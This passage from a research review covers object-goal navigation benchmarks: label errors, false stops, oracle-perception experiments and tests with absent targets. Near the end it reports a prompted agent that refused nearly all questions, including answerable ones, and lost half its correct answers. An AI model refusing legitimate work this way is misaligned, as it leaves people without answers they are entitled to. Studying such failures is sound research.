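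Zhou and colleagues illustrate two versions of the problem. In one episode, an agent looking for a television stopped in front of an unlabelled one. The simulator scored a failure because the nearest labelled television was 11.3 m away. In another, an agent stopped beside a kitchen island with the requested sink in view. The sink was labelled, but all the accepted viewpoints were on other sides of the island, the nearest 1.61 m away. In both episodes, the agent's report of success was true.

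Two sets of labels for the same building can also disagree. Feng and colleagues compared the two sets for their Gibson homes, one used to decide success and the other to feed the simulator's semantic sensor. In one home, the sensor's labels include two bottles that are missing from the map used for scoring. In another, the scoring map contains a clock, but the sensor's labels have no clock category. PreNav succeeded in 32 of the 57 clock searches in that home with an ordinary detector, but in none when the researchers replaced the detector with the sensor's supposedly perfect labels.

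Liu and colleagues made the largest check of labels, examining the benchmarks on which they tested StopWatch. The labels in HM3D, MP3D and HSSD are free text with no common convention, so an agent sent to find a couch gets no credit for stopping at one labeled "sofa". The researchers merged 2,408 raw labels into 540 object classes and accepted any instance of the goal's class. Other labels were missing or wrong, so they compared rendered images with the labels, flagged each combination of scene and category with repeated errors, and dropped every episode that depended on a flagged combination.

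The merged vocabulary, the dropped episodes and a revised success rule make up what they call the clean evaluation. The revised rule requires a stop within 0.25 m of a place from which the goal fills more than 5% of the image. The number of episodes that survived varies a great deal:

| Benchmark | Original episodes | Clean episodes | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D v2, six categories | 1,000 | 905 | 10% |
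| HM3D-OVON, goal categories not used in training | 3,000 | 2,309 | 23% |
| HSSD, six categories | 1,248 | 909 | 27% |
| HM3D-OVON, goal categories used in training | 3,000 | 1,937 | 35% |
| MP3D, 21 categories | 2,195 | 1,078 | 51% |

The effect can be large. Liu and colleagues tested the expert program that had produced their training demonstrations. The program stops only at objects that the merged vocabulary accepts as the goal. In the HM3D-OVON test with unfamiliar categories, it succeeded in 96% of clean episodes, and nearly all its failures were unfinished searches. Under the official rules, it succeeded in only 72% of the full set. They attribute the difference to stops at acceptable objects that the official rules reject. An auditor who trusted the official labels would therefore have reported false stops in nearly a quarter of episodes, even though the program made almost none.

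### How far corrections could lower the rates

That result comes from a test with 49 goal names, many of which have synonyms. The audits of VLFM and MarvisNav on HM3D v2 used only six common categories, so the naming problem should be smaller there. Wang and colleagues inspected all 1,000 episodes of that benchmark by hand and listed 52 as invalid. In 38 the labels were wrong or missing, in 10 the scan of the home had holes or other damage, and in 4 the part of the building that the robot could reach contained no valid target. A single home accounts for 13 of the 52.

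In the worst case, such errors would have made the audit count a correct stop as false in every invalid episode. Removing those episodes would then remove as many false stops as possible.

| False stops on HM3D v2 | VLFM | MarvisNav |
|---|---|---|
| As audited, 1,000 episodes | 19.4% | 11.2% |
| Worst case without the 52 episodes that Wang and colleagues list | 15.0% | 6.3% |
| Worst case without the 95 episodes that Liu and colleagues removed | 10.9% | 1.9% |

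The true reduction is almost certainly smaller than the one in the bottom row. Liu and colleagues removed whole combinations of home and category, including episodes in which an agent could reach a correctly labelled target and get credit for it. They also removed episodes with no reachable target, where a correct stop is impossible. If false stops were as common in the removed episodes as in the rest, removing those episodes would not change the rate.

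VLFM's success rate supports the same conclusion. In Liu and colleagues' own runs, it was 64.7% on the original benchmark and 66.5% in the clean evaluation. If all 95 removed episodes had been correct stops scored as failures, dropping them would have raised it to 71.5%. This evidence is rough because the success rule also changed, and the new one is stricter in some respects. However, neither group can have caught every error, and a check that looked for repeated missing labels would have missed an isolated one. VLFM's rate of false success declarations on HM3D v2 is probably between 15% and 19%.

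On MP3D, bad episodes could in principle account for all of MarvisNav's false positives. Liu and colleagues removed 1,117 of the 2,195 episodes, and MarvisNav had only about 733 false positives. The 33% in the table is therefore the least trustworthy of the high figures, and it does not establish that MarvisNav stops at the wrong object in a third of its searches.

Better evidence comes from an audit started after the labels were corrected. StopWatch failed in 703 of the 2,309 clean HM3D-OVON episodes, and 509 of those failures were wrong stops, or 22% of the clean episodes. Liu and colleagues compared what its perception model reported at each stop with what was in view. In 241 episodes, the model reported a goal that was not visible. These are false success declarations in the strict sense and make up 10.4% of clean episodes and 34% of failures. In another 183, the goal was visible but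 the model underestimated its distance, so the agent stopped too early on the way to the right object. The remaining wrong stops had other explanations or none that the researchers could identify.

In one of StopWatch's failures, the agent was searching for a book. At step 450, the perception model falsely detected a book in view within half a metre, and the agent stopped 13.2 m from the nearest one. Such a stop would still be a failure even if the evaluation accepted synonyms for the target and included missing viewpoints.

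Bad labels thus inflate the audited rates without explaining them away, at least for StopWatch. For the strongest general-purpose models, the balance may be quite different. Zhou and colleagues examined one run of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on each of three object-search benchmarks, 300 episodes in all. It failed in 63. Their review classified those failures as follows:

- 39 with the target visible at the end
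- 16 unfinished searches
- 5 wrong targets
- 2 unreachable goals
- 1 dispute about whether the object belonged to the requested category.

Only 5 of 300 episodes (1.7%) were clear cases of stopping at the wrong thing. Counting every rejected stop as a false positive would have added most of the 39 episodes with a visible target and made the rate several times as high. With so few cases, the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 4%.

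Their wider screening found a similar pattern. It covered 953 stops, from 48 runs by various models, that were more than 1 m from an accepted viewpoint. The target was visible in the last three images before 699 of these stops and not visible before 129, and the check was inconclusive for 125. Counting stops with the target in view raised Opus 5.5's success rate from 80% to 92%, and raised the rate of a volunteer who searched the HM3D v1 homes with the same controls from 85% to 97%. People seldom mistake a sofa for a bed at close range, so the equal gains suggest that many of these episodes were scored wrongly.

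There are two reasons for caution. A robot that stops with the target in view may still be across the room from it, and so hasn't reached it. The reviewer was also Claude Opus 5.5, in a separate session, and no person checked its verdicts. If the model mistook a bench for a couch while navigating, it could easily make the same mistake when reviewing the same images, and the false stop would then be counted as a stop with the target in view. However, the researchers replayed 600 trajectories by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and compared 89 distant stops with the building's geometry and labelled objects, which makes gross errors less likely.

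### The cause of a failure, and the missing target

An audit records how each episode ended, but it can't establish that the agent would have succeeded if it had kept searching. An agent that stopped at a look-alike might otherwise have found the real target, but it might also have run out of steps or stopped at another look-alike.

When Wu and colleagues added a verifier to VLFM, false stops and false rejects together fell from 33.2% to 15.7% of episodes, but the success rate rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Timeouts, collisions and unfinished searches rose from 3.2% to 18.2%. Most of the episodes in which the verifier prevented a bad decision about a candidate failed in some other way. The original audit therefore does not show that better stopping could prevent nine failures in ten.

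Inefficient exploration can also contribute to false success declarations, because the robot meets more look-alikes before it reaches the target. An auditor would attribute the resulting false positives to the detector, although a shorter route would have prevented some of them. To separate such causes, an experimenter has to change one part of the system and rerun the same episodes.

These audits also can't show what the agent would do in a home without the target. They include a few such searches by accident, such as the episodes with every target on another floor, but the published categories don't record how the agent behaved in those. Wang and colleagues' list of invalid episodes includes another, which asks for a sofa in a basement that has none. Wang and colleagues recommend removing it from the benchmark, and Liu and colleagues also exclude goals that the robot cannot reach. These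 exclusions are sensible for a test that assumes a target, but they also discard the episodes in which the right answer would have been NOT-FOUND.

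## Experiments that replace the agent's perception

A simulator stores the name and position of every object in a home, so an experimenter can run an agent as usual, then run it again on the same episodes with correct information about what is in view. Failures that disappear in the second run depended on perception, while the rest have some other cause, such as slow exploration.

Some experiments replace the agent's decision to stop instead of its perception. An "oracle stop" ends the episode as a success as soon as the agent is within the permitted distance of a target. This method is less precise because it removes false stops and failures to stop together. It also gives credit to an agent that merely happens to pass the target, which Anderson and colleagues argued against in 2018.

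Both methods give an upper limit on what better perception could achieve. The information is "correct" only in the sense that it matches the simulator's labels, which also determine success. If the simulator labels a sofa as a bed, an agent given this information goes to the sofa when searching for a bed, and the search counts as a success.

### A policy that reaches the target and doesn't stop

Liu and colleagues designed StopWatch after an experiment of this kind. They trained two versions of the same small VLM on the same expert demonstrations. One version received the camera images and its own earlier actions. The other also received, before every action, a short text compiled from the simulator's labels that listed the objects in view and, if the goal was visible, the distance to it. Both versions then searched for unfamiliar object categories in the same 3,000 episodes.

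The version without the text came within 0.25 m of an accepted viewing position in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. With the text, it came that close in 94% and succeeded in 89%. Wrong stops (all stops that missed the success criterion) fell from 23% of episodes to zero, and every remaining failure was a timeout. The table also includes the finished StopWatch system, which the researchers ran on the 2,309 episodes that passed their label check.

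| Outcome, as a share of all episodes | Policy without text | Policy with correct text | StopWatch, predicted text | StopWatch, correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 52.3% | 89.3% | 69.6% | 91.6% |
| Wrong stop after coming within 0.25 m | 6.1% | 0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Wrong stop without ever coming that close | 16.9% | 0% | 18.5% | 2.2% |
| Timeout after coming within 0.25 m | 17.9% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
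| Timeout without ever coming that close | 6.8% | 6.1% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the episodes in which the agent reached the target and still failed. These make up half of the first policy's failures, and three quarters of them are timeouts. The third row is more relevant to false success declarations. In 507 of the 690 wrong stops, the agent had never been near the target. The correct text eliminated both kinds of failure, which suggests that both happen because the network can't tell whether the target is in view, so it sometimes walks past the target and sometimes stops at something else.

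The share of episodes in which the agent reached a target rose by 18 percentage points, so many of the wrong stops had evidently cut short searches that could have succeeded. The verifier that Wu and colleagues added to VLFM had a much smaller effect on success. A verifier can only reject bad candidates, whereas with the correct text, the agent also learns when the real target comes into view.

The wording of the text partly explains why wrong stops disappeared completely. It gave the distance in bands, with boundaries at 0.15 m and 0.25 m. The limit for success was also 0.25 m, so the policy could almost read from the text when a stop would count. In the finished system, the nearest band is "under 0.5 m", and 3% of episodes still end in a wrong stop with correct text. Some of those agents may have stopped just outside the limit.

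Other stops may have occurred because the agent ran out of places to search. The expert program that produced the demonstrations reads the labels directly, yet it stopped without reaching a target in 63 of the same 2,309 episodes, apparently because it had nothing left to explore. Stopping is the agent's only way to give up, so such a stop isn't a recognition error.

The main result also holds in other buildings. On two further benchmarks that Liu and colleagues built, correct text reduced StopWatch's wrong stops from 28% to 1% of episodes in MP3D homes and from 25% to 2% in HSSD homes.

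### Why the policy doesn't recognise its target

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the demonstrations. The expert explores the same way whatever the target, so a network that copies the expert's exploration can also search for new categories. But to stop, the network has to recognise the goal. It has to learn this from the single stop in each demonstration, which is always at a familiar category.

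Success rates with and without correct text support this account. A policy without the text succeeded in 72.7% of episodes with familiar categories and 63.6% of those with unfamiliar ones. StopWatch, given correct text, succeeded in 92.8% and 91.6%. Exploration therefore carried over almost fully to new categories, unlike recognition.

But the substitution doesn't establish that the shortage of stops caused the poor recognition. To test that, the researchers would have had to vary the number of stops in the training data. They also cite earlier findings that training a VLM to output actions can damage its existing visual and language knowledge, which would also produce this pattern.

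Training a separate perception model on the labels of every frame and having it write the text raised success on unfamiliar categories from 63.6% to 69.6%. Text with only the list of objects gave 68.7%, while text with only the distance lowered success to 60.1%. When a single network had to write the text and then act, success fell to 50.7%. That network reported the goal in 70% of the frames where it was visible, compared with 78% for the separate model.

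There is little sign that the predicted text made false declarations rarer. Timeouts made up 25% of episodes for the first policy and 8% for StopWatch, but wrong stops were about as common, at 23% and 22%. The comparison is uncontrolled because the two systems had different training data and the StopWatch results exclude episodes with bad labels.

### Which perception errors cost the most

To find out which errors limited StopWatch's success, Liu and colleagues corrected its text in two steps. They first corrected the distance, but only in frames where the goal was in view and the model had listed it. Success rose from 69.6% to 78.6%. When they also corrected the list of objects, success rose to 91.6%, 4.5 points below the expert program.

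The first step did not change reports of a goal that wasn't there, so it could not prevent the stops they caused. The second step's 13 points therefore include any benefit from removing those reports, as well as the benefit from detecting targets the model had missed.

Among the system's 703 failures, the researchers found, besides the 241 false positives and 183 wrong distances already mentioned:

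- 62 false negatives, where the agent timed out after reaching a visible goal that the model had not reported
- 94 timeouts in which the agent never reached a goal
- 90 failures with correct text
- 33 others.

False positives outnumber false negatives by almost four to one, but the definitions exaggerate the difference. If the model misses a real book across the room and later reports a book that isn't there, the episode counts only as a false positive. A miss counts as a false negative only if the agent reaches the target and then runs out of time.

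### Changing the perception model

To test whether a stronger perception model would solve the problem, Liu and colleagues kept the policy and replaced the model that lists the objects. They supplied the correct distance whenever the model correctly listed the goal, so the results are comparable with the 78.6% from the first correction, not with the original 69.6%.

In the table, goal recall is the share of frames with a visible goal in which the model reports the goal. Object F1 covers all objects and is high only if the model reports most of the labelled objects and few that aren't labelled.

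| Perception model | Goal recall | Object F1 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, without training for the task | 83.2 | 48.6 | 66.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 89.7 | 57.8 | 72.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.9 | 58.6 | 81.4% |
| StopWatch's own model | 77.9 | 71.3 | 78.6% |
| Correct labels | – | – | 91.1% |

StopWatch's own model had the lowest recall of the four but outperformed Qwen and Luna, whose false positives outweighed the benefit of recognising more real goals. Liu and colleagues conclude that higher recall helps only where it does not bring more false positives. Astra almost never missed a goal that the agent had reached, and its advantage came mostly from small objects. It needed at least 9 seconds per step, compared with 1 second for StopWatch's model.

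The conclusion is plausible, but F1 is an indirect measure of false finds. A model's F1 score drops if it reports a lamp that isn't there, but this need not cause a false stop when the robot is looking for a book. Luna and Astra also have nearly equal F1 scores but differ by 8.5 points in success, so recall probably explains most of the gap between them.

A similar trade-off appears in a modular system. In *AnyGoal*, James, Fernando and colleagues (2026) tested four detector set-ups in a system with two simulated robots that share a map. The robots looked for 2,669 targets, each given as a name, a photograph or a description. With SAM 3, a detector with high recall, 80.2% of failures were false stops, meaning stops more than 1 m from a target. With YOLO-World, which misses more targets, the robots ran out of steps in 42.3% of failures, and the remaining 58% or so were false stops.

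The system with SAM 3 failed in 47.6% of its searches, and false stops ended about 38% of all its searches. False stops made up a larger share of failures with SAM 3, but this doesn't prove that SAM 3 caused more of them, because that share also rises when timeouts become successes. The researchers also set confidence thresholds separately for different detectors, so the swap changed more than the detector.

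A newer detector doesn't necessarily make object search more successful. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, combined six detectors with the same hand-written exploration rule in Gibson homes. Success ranged from 76.0% to 83.8%. Mask R-CNN, an old detector, did best after extra training on Gibson images, beating the much newer RF-DETR and YOLOv11. The standard version of Mask R-CNN reached only 77.7%.

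### Earlier substitutions

Well before StopWatch, researchers had measured how much poor perception lowers performance. *Learning to Map for Active Semantic Goal Navigation* (Georgakis, Bucher and colleagues, 2021) gave its agent an oracle stop. *MOPA* (Raychaudhuri, Campari and colleagues, 2023) and *VoroNav* (Wu, Mu and colleagues, 2024) later replaced the detector's output with the simulator's labels.

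| System | What the experiment replaced | Test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Map | Stop decision | 795 difficult MP3D episodes | 32.7% | 50.8% |
| MOPA | Object labels | ObjectNav in HM3D homes | 30% | 64% |
| MOPA | Object labels | Three objects in a set order, HM3D homes | 29% | 81% |
| VoroNav | Object labels | ObjectNav in HM3D homes | 42.0% | 67.6% |
| VoroNav | Object labels | ObjectNav in HSSD homes | 41.0% | 59.7% |

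The gains are large in all of these experiments, but none separates false stops from missed targets. At the time, better perception improved success far more than better planning did. In VoroNav, a simple rule that always went to the nearest frontier succeeded in 63.5% of HM3D episodes with correct labels, while the full system, which used a language model to plan its route, succeeded in 42.0% with a real detector.

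The results of Georgakis and colleagues also illustrate why it is hard to assign each failure to a single cause. An oracle stop raised success by 18 points, and so did replacing the agent's walking routine with shortest paths to its chosen destinations. Together the two changes raised it by 48 points, to 80.5%. Many episodes evidently had both problems, so fixing only one was not enough for them to succeed.

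### Stopping too readily and walking past

These results appear to conflict with the audits of modular systems, in which false stops are a leading cause of failure. The policy diagnosed in StopWatch instead passes its target without stopping. The difference probably comes from how each design decides to stop.

A modular system that commits to a target after a single detection will tend to stop too readily, because the risk of a false alarm grows over a long search, while a real target missed in one image may appear in the next. *ScheNav* (2026) supports the idea that search length matters. Its agent, which had a schematic map of the way to its target, committed to a wrong object in 16.3% of its failures, and wrong commitments became the main cause of failure as the guidance became weaker.

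A policy trained on demonstrations tends instead to keep moving when it should stop. Stops are so rare in its training data that when the network is unsure, moving on is nearly always the better prediction. An unfamiliar object may never raise the stop probability enough to trigger a stop. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) reports the same problem in real homes, where an end-to-end policy often detected the goal but failed to stop near it.

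These are only tendencies. The end-to-end policy in the StopWatch experiment stopped wrongly about as often as it timed out. A trained policy can also stop too early. In *AlphaNav*, Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) trained one to follow written directions through a building. Over three training runs, it came within 3 m of its destination in 62% of episodes on average and succeeded in 53%. With an oracle stop, one of the trained models succeeded in 72.5%. Stopping whenever the policy came within 3 m could have raised success only to about 62%, so most of the remaining gain must have come from episodes that the policy had ended before getting that close.

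Raychaudhuri and colleagues set a high detection threshold, 0.95, for their modular system. In a test with coloured cylinders as targets, the system ran out of steps in 40% of episodes and stopped in the wrong place in 10%.

Part of the conflict also comes from how failures are counted, because an agent that walks past its target may later stop somewhere else. LightNav-0, another end-to-end policy, did this in 10.3% of the clean episodes and timed out after reaching a target in only about 5%. In an episode with a kitchen cabinet as the goal, it came within 2 cm of an accepted position, walked on and stopped 9.2 m away. This episode would correctly count as a failure to stop at the target in a study of missed opportunities and as a wrong stop in an audit of endings.

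### Expectation or visual resemblance

A VLM can mistake a sofa for a bed because they look alike. It might also report a bed where there is none, because it learned from its training text which objects usually belong in which rooms, or because a prompt to find the bed implies that there is one.

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change one factor while holding the other constant. This could mean placing the same sofa in a bedroom and in a living room, or showing a model the same images with two prompts, one stating that the home contains a bed and the other leaving this open. If false stops became more common when only the expectation changed, expectation would be a cause. No published experiment appears to have done this for the decision to stop.

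MOPA's multi-object benchmark has two versions with targets in identical positions, one with coloured cylinders and the other with household objects, which are harder to recognise. Raychaudhuri and colleagues placed the targets without regard to room type, so the room provided no useful clue. The agent succeeded in 52% of episodes with cylinders and 29% with household objects, but in 81% of both when it was given correct object labels. The visual difficulty of the targets therefore accounts for the whole gap, although the two versions used differently trained detectors. The experiment measured success, not false stops.

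*HEAL* (2025) tested the effect of expectation without using images. It gave language models a household task and a written list of the objects in the scene, with one object that the task required deleted. In one example, a model planning to wash clothes still referred to a washing machine that had been deleted from the list. Expectation alone can therefore cause a model to include an absent object in its plan. The experiment did not test whether expectation can also cause a model to report an absent object in a camera image.

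Most navigation research on language priors concerns where to search. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) scores a model's expectations by how much area a robot covers before it finds the target, which doesn't measure false stops. In VoroNav, the language model rates possible routes and a separate detector identifies the target. When the labels were correct, removing the language model's advice lowered success in HM3D homes only from 67.6% to 67.3%.

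The StopWatch experiment is limited evidence that expectation does not cause false stops within the policy. The policy given correct text never stopped wrongly, even though it always had the goal's name and information about the kind of room it was in. However, the text was always correct during training, which favored relying on it. Expectation could still affect the perception model, which receives the goal's name before it lists the objects in view. Running that model on the same images with different goal names would show whether asking for a book makes it more likely to report one. Liu and colleagues do not report such a test.

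MarvisNav may have another source of false stops. Its VLM can trigger a lower detection threshold, so a mistaken expectation could lead the robot to stop falsely on a weak detection. The main experiments by Wang and colleagues vary the VLM and how it receives the robot's exploration history, but they do not vary this threshold rule.

The confusions that Wu and colleagues found in VLFM's detector offer some evidence of whether it errs because of an object's appearance or its surroundings. It probably mistakes a sofa for a bed more because of the sofa's shape than its surroundings, since people rarely expect a bed in a living room. Either could explain why it mistakes a sink for a toilet, because the two look somewhat alike and often stand in the same room.

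## Tests in which the target does not exist

To measure how an agent behaves in a home without the target, researchers have to request missing objects and let the agent answer NOT-FOUND. They also have to count both false success declarations when the target is absent and false NOT-FOUND answers when it is present, because an agent could avoid the first error by always answering NOT-FOUND or the second by always declaring success.

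*Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (Koh, Dinesh and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated robot arm that has to pick up an object in or near a container, sometimes after removing a cover. The robot can also "defer", or decline to grasp anything. It deferred correctly in all five of the 25 test episodes that had no target, and retrieved the target in 14 of the other 20. The researchers' adaptations of two other systems, DovSG and ActPerMoMa, also deferred correctly in all five, but they retrieved the target in only 2 and 1 of the 19 episodes that contained it. When the researchers removed the defer action from their own system, it still succeeded in 13 of 20 episodes with a target but in none of the five without one. With only five such episodes, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of barely 50%.

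Requests for missing objects are probably common. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people misremembered an object's location in about one trial in seven. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 50 people watched videos of indoor spaces and wrote 500 questions for a robot. Of these questions, 32.4% lacked something the robot would need to answer them. Only some of those were about missing objects, since the figure also includes vague questions and matters of taste.

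### An impossible twin for every instruction

Su and colleagues built a test, also called VLN-NF, in which half the targets are absent. They started from REVERIE, an existing collection of instructions for MP3D buildings that each name a room and an object in it. The agent moves between fixed viewpoints, with a panoramic image at each, instead of taking 0.25 m steps. The researchers made an impossible version of each instruction as follows:

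1. A language model, GPT-3.5, receives the instruction and a list of the objects in the room. It replaces the target with a plausible object that is not on the list and adjusts the verb. An instruction to turn off the exhaust fan in the laundry room became one to sit on the stool there.
2. An object detector searches for the new object in every panorama of the room. If it reports the object anywhere with a confidence above 0.7, the language model has to choose another.
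3. The original and the rewritten instruction form a pair with the same building, starting point and room.

The main test has 718 pairs from ten buildings absent from the training data. Annotators checked a random 5% of the data against all the panoramas of the rooms and found errors in fewer than 2% of cases. If the sample came from the whole collection of 3,314 pairs, it contained about 166 pairs and at most three errors, so the true error rate could be as high as 5%.

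Pairing is a good control because the journey to the room is equally hard whether or not the target is there. But the detector check probably makes the test too easy. If the detector mistakes a laundry basket for a stool, the procedure rejects the stool as a target and picks another object. The remaining targets are therefore mostly ones that the detector doesn't confuse with anything in the room. In a real home, people may well ask a robot to find a stool in a room that has only a basket resembling one.

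The wording might also reveal which instructions are impossible. Wu, Zhou and colleagues found this problem in their test of questions about scanned buildings. After training on examples, a model declined 83% of the questions it should have declined. It declined the same share when trained with random images and 86% when trained on text alone, so it had learned to recognise the questions by their wording. Su and colleagues find modest differences between the vocabulary of their instructions and that of REVERIE, but do not report how well a text-only model would do.

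### Scoring the search as well as the answer

In VLN-NF, the agent can end the episode by selecting an object, which counts as the answer FOUND, or by answering NOT-FOUND. The simplest score is the share of episodes in which it enters the right room and gives the right answer. An agent that guesses from the doorway would still be right about half the time, so the researchers also reward searching. Their main score, REV-SPL (short for Reach–Explore–Verify SPL), is equivalent to

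REV-SPL = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ · Dᵢ · Cᵢ · min(pᵢ/ℓᵢ, ℓᵢ/pᵢ)

For each of the N episodes, R is 1 if the agent enters the right room and D is 1 if its answer is right; each is 0 otherwise. C is the agent's coverage, here the share of the room's labelled objects that are visible from its route. The last factor depends on p, the length of the agent's route inside the room, and ℓ, the length of a reference route, and is 1 only if the two are equal.

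If the instruction includes a landmark, such as "beside the chair", the reference route is the shortest tour of the viewpoints from which the original target is visible. Otherwise, each step of the route goes to the neighbouring viewpoint that reveals the most new objects. The researchers dropped pairs for which this second kind of route revealed less than 85% of the room's objects.

Suppose that four agents look for the stool that is not in the laundry room, and that the reference route is 8 m long.

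| Route in the room | Objects seen | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 90% | NOT-FOUND | 0.9 × 8/10 = 0.72 |
| 2 m | 50% | NOT-FOUND | 0.5 × 2/8 = 0.13 |
| 16 m | 100% | NOT-FOUND | 1 × 8/16 = 0.50 |
| 10 m | 90% | FOUND, at a laundry basket | 0 |

The second agent gets little credit for a correct answer because it barely looked. This is sensible when the target is absent, since it is reasonable to require a thorough search before an agent reports absence. But the formula also applies when the target is present, and one good look can be enough to find it. An agent that sees a real exhaust fan from the doorway and stops after 1 m has done everything right, yet it can earn at most an eighth of a point.

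### ROAM's two stages and its stopping rule

Su and colleagues also propose a system called ROAM (Room-Object Aware Movement). A trained navigation policy called DUET first takes the robot to the named room. A language model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, then chooses where to go within the room. It receives image captions, a list of detected objects, and an estimate of how far the floor extends in each direction before a wall or door frame.

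ROAM answers FOUND as soon as a detector reports the target with a confidence of at least 0.75. Because one detection is enough, the risk of a false FOUND grows with every view. The language model is prompted to answer NOT-FOUND once it has explored every viewpoint in the room, or if it is moving in circles and concludes that no other objects are hidden. The search can also end when its budget runs out. ROAM does not measure coverage during the search, so a NOT-FOUND answer depends mostly on the language model's judgement that it has finished.

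The researchers compared ROAM with four other systems. One was DUET alone, to which they added a NOT-FOUND option. In the other three, a general-purpose model chooses every move. NavGPT works from text descriptions, MapGPT adds a map in words, and SoM-Gemini chooses among numbered marks on the images. The table gives results for the 1,436 episodes in unfamiliar buildings. The third column of figures is the second divided by the first.

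| System | Reached the room | Reached it and answered correctly | Correct answers among those that reached it | Objects seen | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% | 69.5% | 4.2% |
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 66% | 59.1% | 1.0% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 47% | 63.3% | 3.2% |
| SoM-Gemini | 39.4% | 22.0% | 56% | 80.9% | 1.5% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 82.1% | 6.1% |
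| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% | 82.8% | 5.6% |

An agent that always gave the same answer would be right in about 50% of the rooms it reached. ROAM was right in about two thirds, hardly more than DUET, so most of its advantage over DUET in correct answers came from reaching the room more often. Seeing more made little difference to how often the agent answered correctly. When the researchers removed the floor estimates from the GPT-3.5 version, coverage fell from 82.1% to 79.2%, but the share of episodes with a correct answer fell only from 37.6% to 37.2%.

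REV-SPL ranks the two versions of ROAM in the opposite order from their rates of correct answers. GPT-4o's routes inside the room were more than twice as long as GPT-3.5's, for almost the same coverage. The scores are low throughout because even correct answers earned few points, an average of 0.16 each with GPT-3.5. Since coverage was typically about 80%, most of the loss must have come from routes much longer or shorter than the reference. These language models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about what current models would do.

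Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how often ROAM answered FOUND when the target was absent, but the published figures for GPT-3.5 put an upper limit of 42% on that rate. With that model, ROAM reached the room and answered wrongly in 21% of all episodes. The target was absent in half of the episodes, so the rate would be 42% if every one of those errors was a FOUND answer in a target-absent episode.

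### Answering NOT-FOUND too early

Su and colleagues did audit the opposite error. They examined the episodes in which ROAM with GPT-3.5 answered NOT-FOUND although the target was in the named room, and assigned each a cause:

- The robot never reached the room (55.7%).
- It had trouble recognising the target (31.0%).
- It explored the room badly (13.3%).

These are shares of the false NOT-FOUND answers. The number of such answers is not published, so the audit doesn't give their rate per episode.

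A robot that never reached the kitchen has no evidence about whether a plate is there. A separate answer for this case, such as "could not reach the kitchen", would have removed more than half of the false reports of absence without any improvement in perception. The owner would also know to open a door rather than conclude that the plate is missing.

The audit helps narrow down the missing rate of false finds. ROAM with GPT-3.5 failed to reach the room in 41% of episodes. Suppose it failed equally often with present and absent targets, and that every failure with a present target counted as a false NOT-FOUND. By the audit's proportions, the robot would then have given a false NOT-FOUND inside the room in another 33% of target-present episodes, bringing the total to about three quarters. These would account for most of its wrong answers, leaving false finds in about 9% of target-absent episodes.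 In that case, ROAM's main fault would be giving up on objects that were there. If fewer of the failed journeys counted as NOT-FOUND answers, the rate of false finds would be higher, up to the limit of 42%.

DUET also tended to give up too soon after the researchers added the NOT-FOUND action and trained it on the reference routes. They attribute this to the lack of any signal that a search is finished. When an agent learns to stop at a bed, the final image shows a bed, but the last image before a correct NOT-FOUND may look like any other view of the room, and whether the answer is correct depends on everything the agent has seen before. A room can also be searched in many equally good ways, so an agent can learn little about when to end another search from a demonstration that ends at a particular viewpoint. Liu and colleagues' policy had trouble learning to stop from demonstrations even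 though each one ended with the target in view.

Models also often answer questions they should decline, even when they have permission to decline. Wu, Zhou and colleagues paired 1,636 answerable questions about scanned buildings with 1,636 that a robot should decline to answer. Some of the questions to decline are about an object that isn't there, such as the material of a teddy bear on a bed that has no teddy bear. People declined 94.2% of these questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.7%, OpenAI's GPT-5 13.2% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.9%. These were leading models in 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

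The researchers then changed the prompt of an agent that explores before answering. With its usual prompt, the agent declined 27% of the questions it should have declined, across all types. A prompt with detailed guidance on when to decline raised this to 99.5%, but only half of the agent's refusals were then justified, the same share as if it had refused every question, since half were answerable. The agent now refused nearly everything and was no better at recognising which questions it could answer. Its score for correct answers fell from 51.8% to 23.6%.

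A failure elsewhere in the robot can have the same effect. In a test on a physical arm, Koh and colleagues made the robot's interface report that a move to a new viewpoint had failed. The robot deferred in all five trials, although the target was present each time. Deferring in this system means only that the robot declines to grasp, but an owner could easily take it to mean that the object is missing. When the interface instead reported a failed grasp, the robot recovered and retrieved the target in all five trials.

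### Coverage as grounds for reporting absence

One way to prevent premature reports of absence is to measure how much of the home the robot has seen and reject such reports until it has seen enough. *Vision to Geometry* (Cai, Kong and colleagues, 2025) builds this check into a system, 3DSPMR, and introduces a test for it, SEER-Bench. The robot gets three possible and two impossible tasks in random order, all in the same home, and keeps its memory from one task to the next.

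In the navigation version, the goal is an object category, a description or a photograph. To make a task impossible, the researchers named a category that the home lacks, changed a description so that it matched nothing there, or used a photograph from another home. For example, they changed a description of a white surfboard near a plant and a television to describe a black one near a bed and an oven. The test has 300 tasks across 60 HM3D scenes, counting each floor as a separate scene.

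3DSPMR decides whether it has searched enough as follows:

1. At each position, the system casts rays from the camera across a floor-plan grid and marks the cells they reach as covered.
2. It calculates each room's coverage as the number of covered cells divided by the number of cells in the room.
3. A VLM examines the stored images and a list of detected objects, picks out what is relevant to the task, and proposes a conclusion.
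4. If any relevant room is below a set coverage threshold, the system rejects the conclusion and keeps exploring.
5. If coverage is sufficient and the VLM has a definite answer, the system accepts it.
6. If the VLM has no answer, the system checks the other rooms. It explores any that it has not yet seen properly, and if none remain, it reports that the task is impossible.

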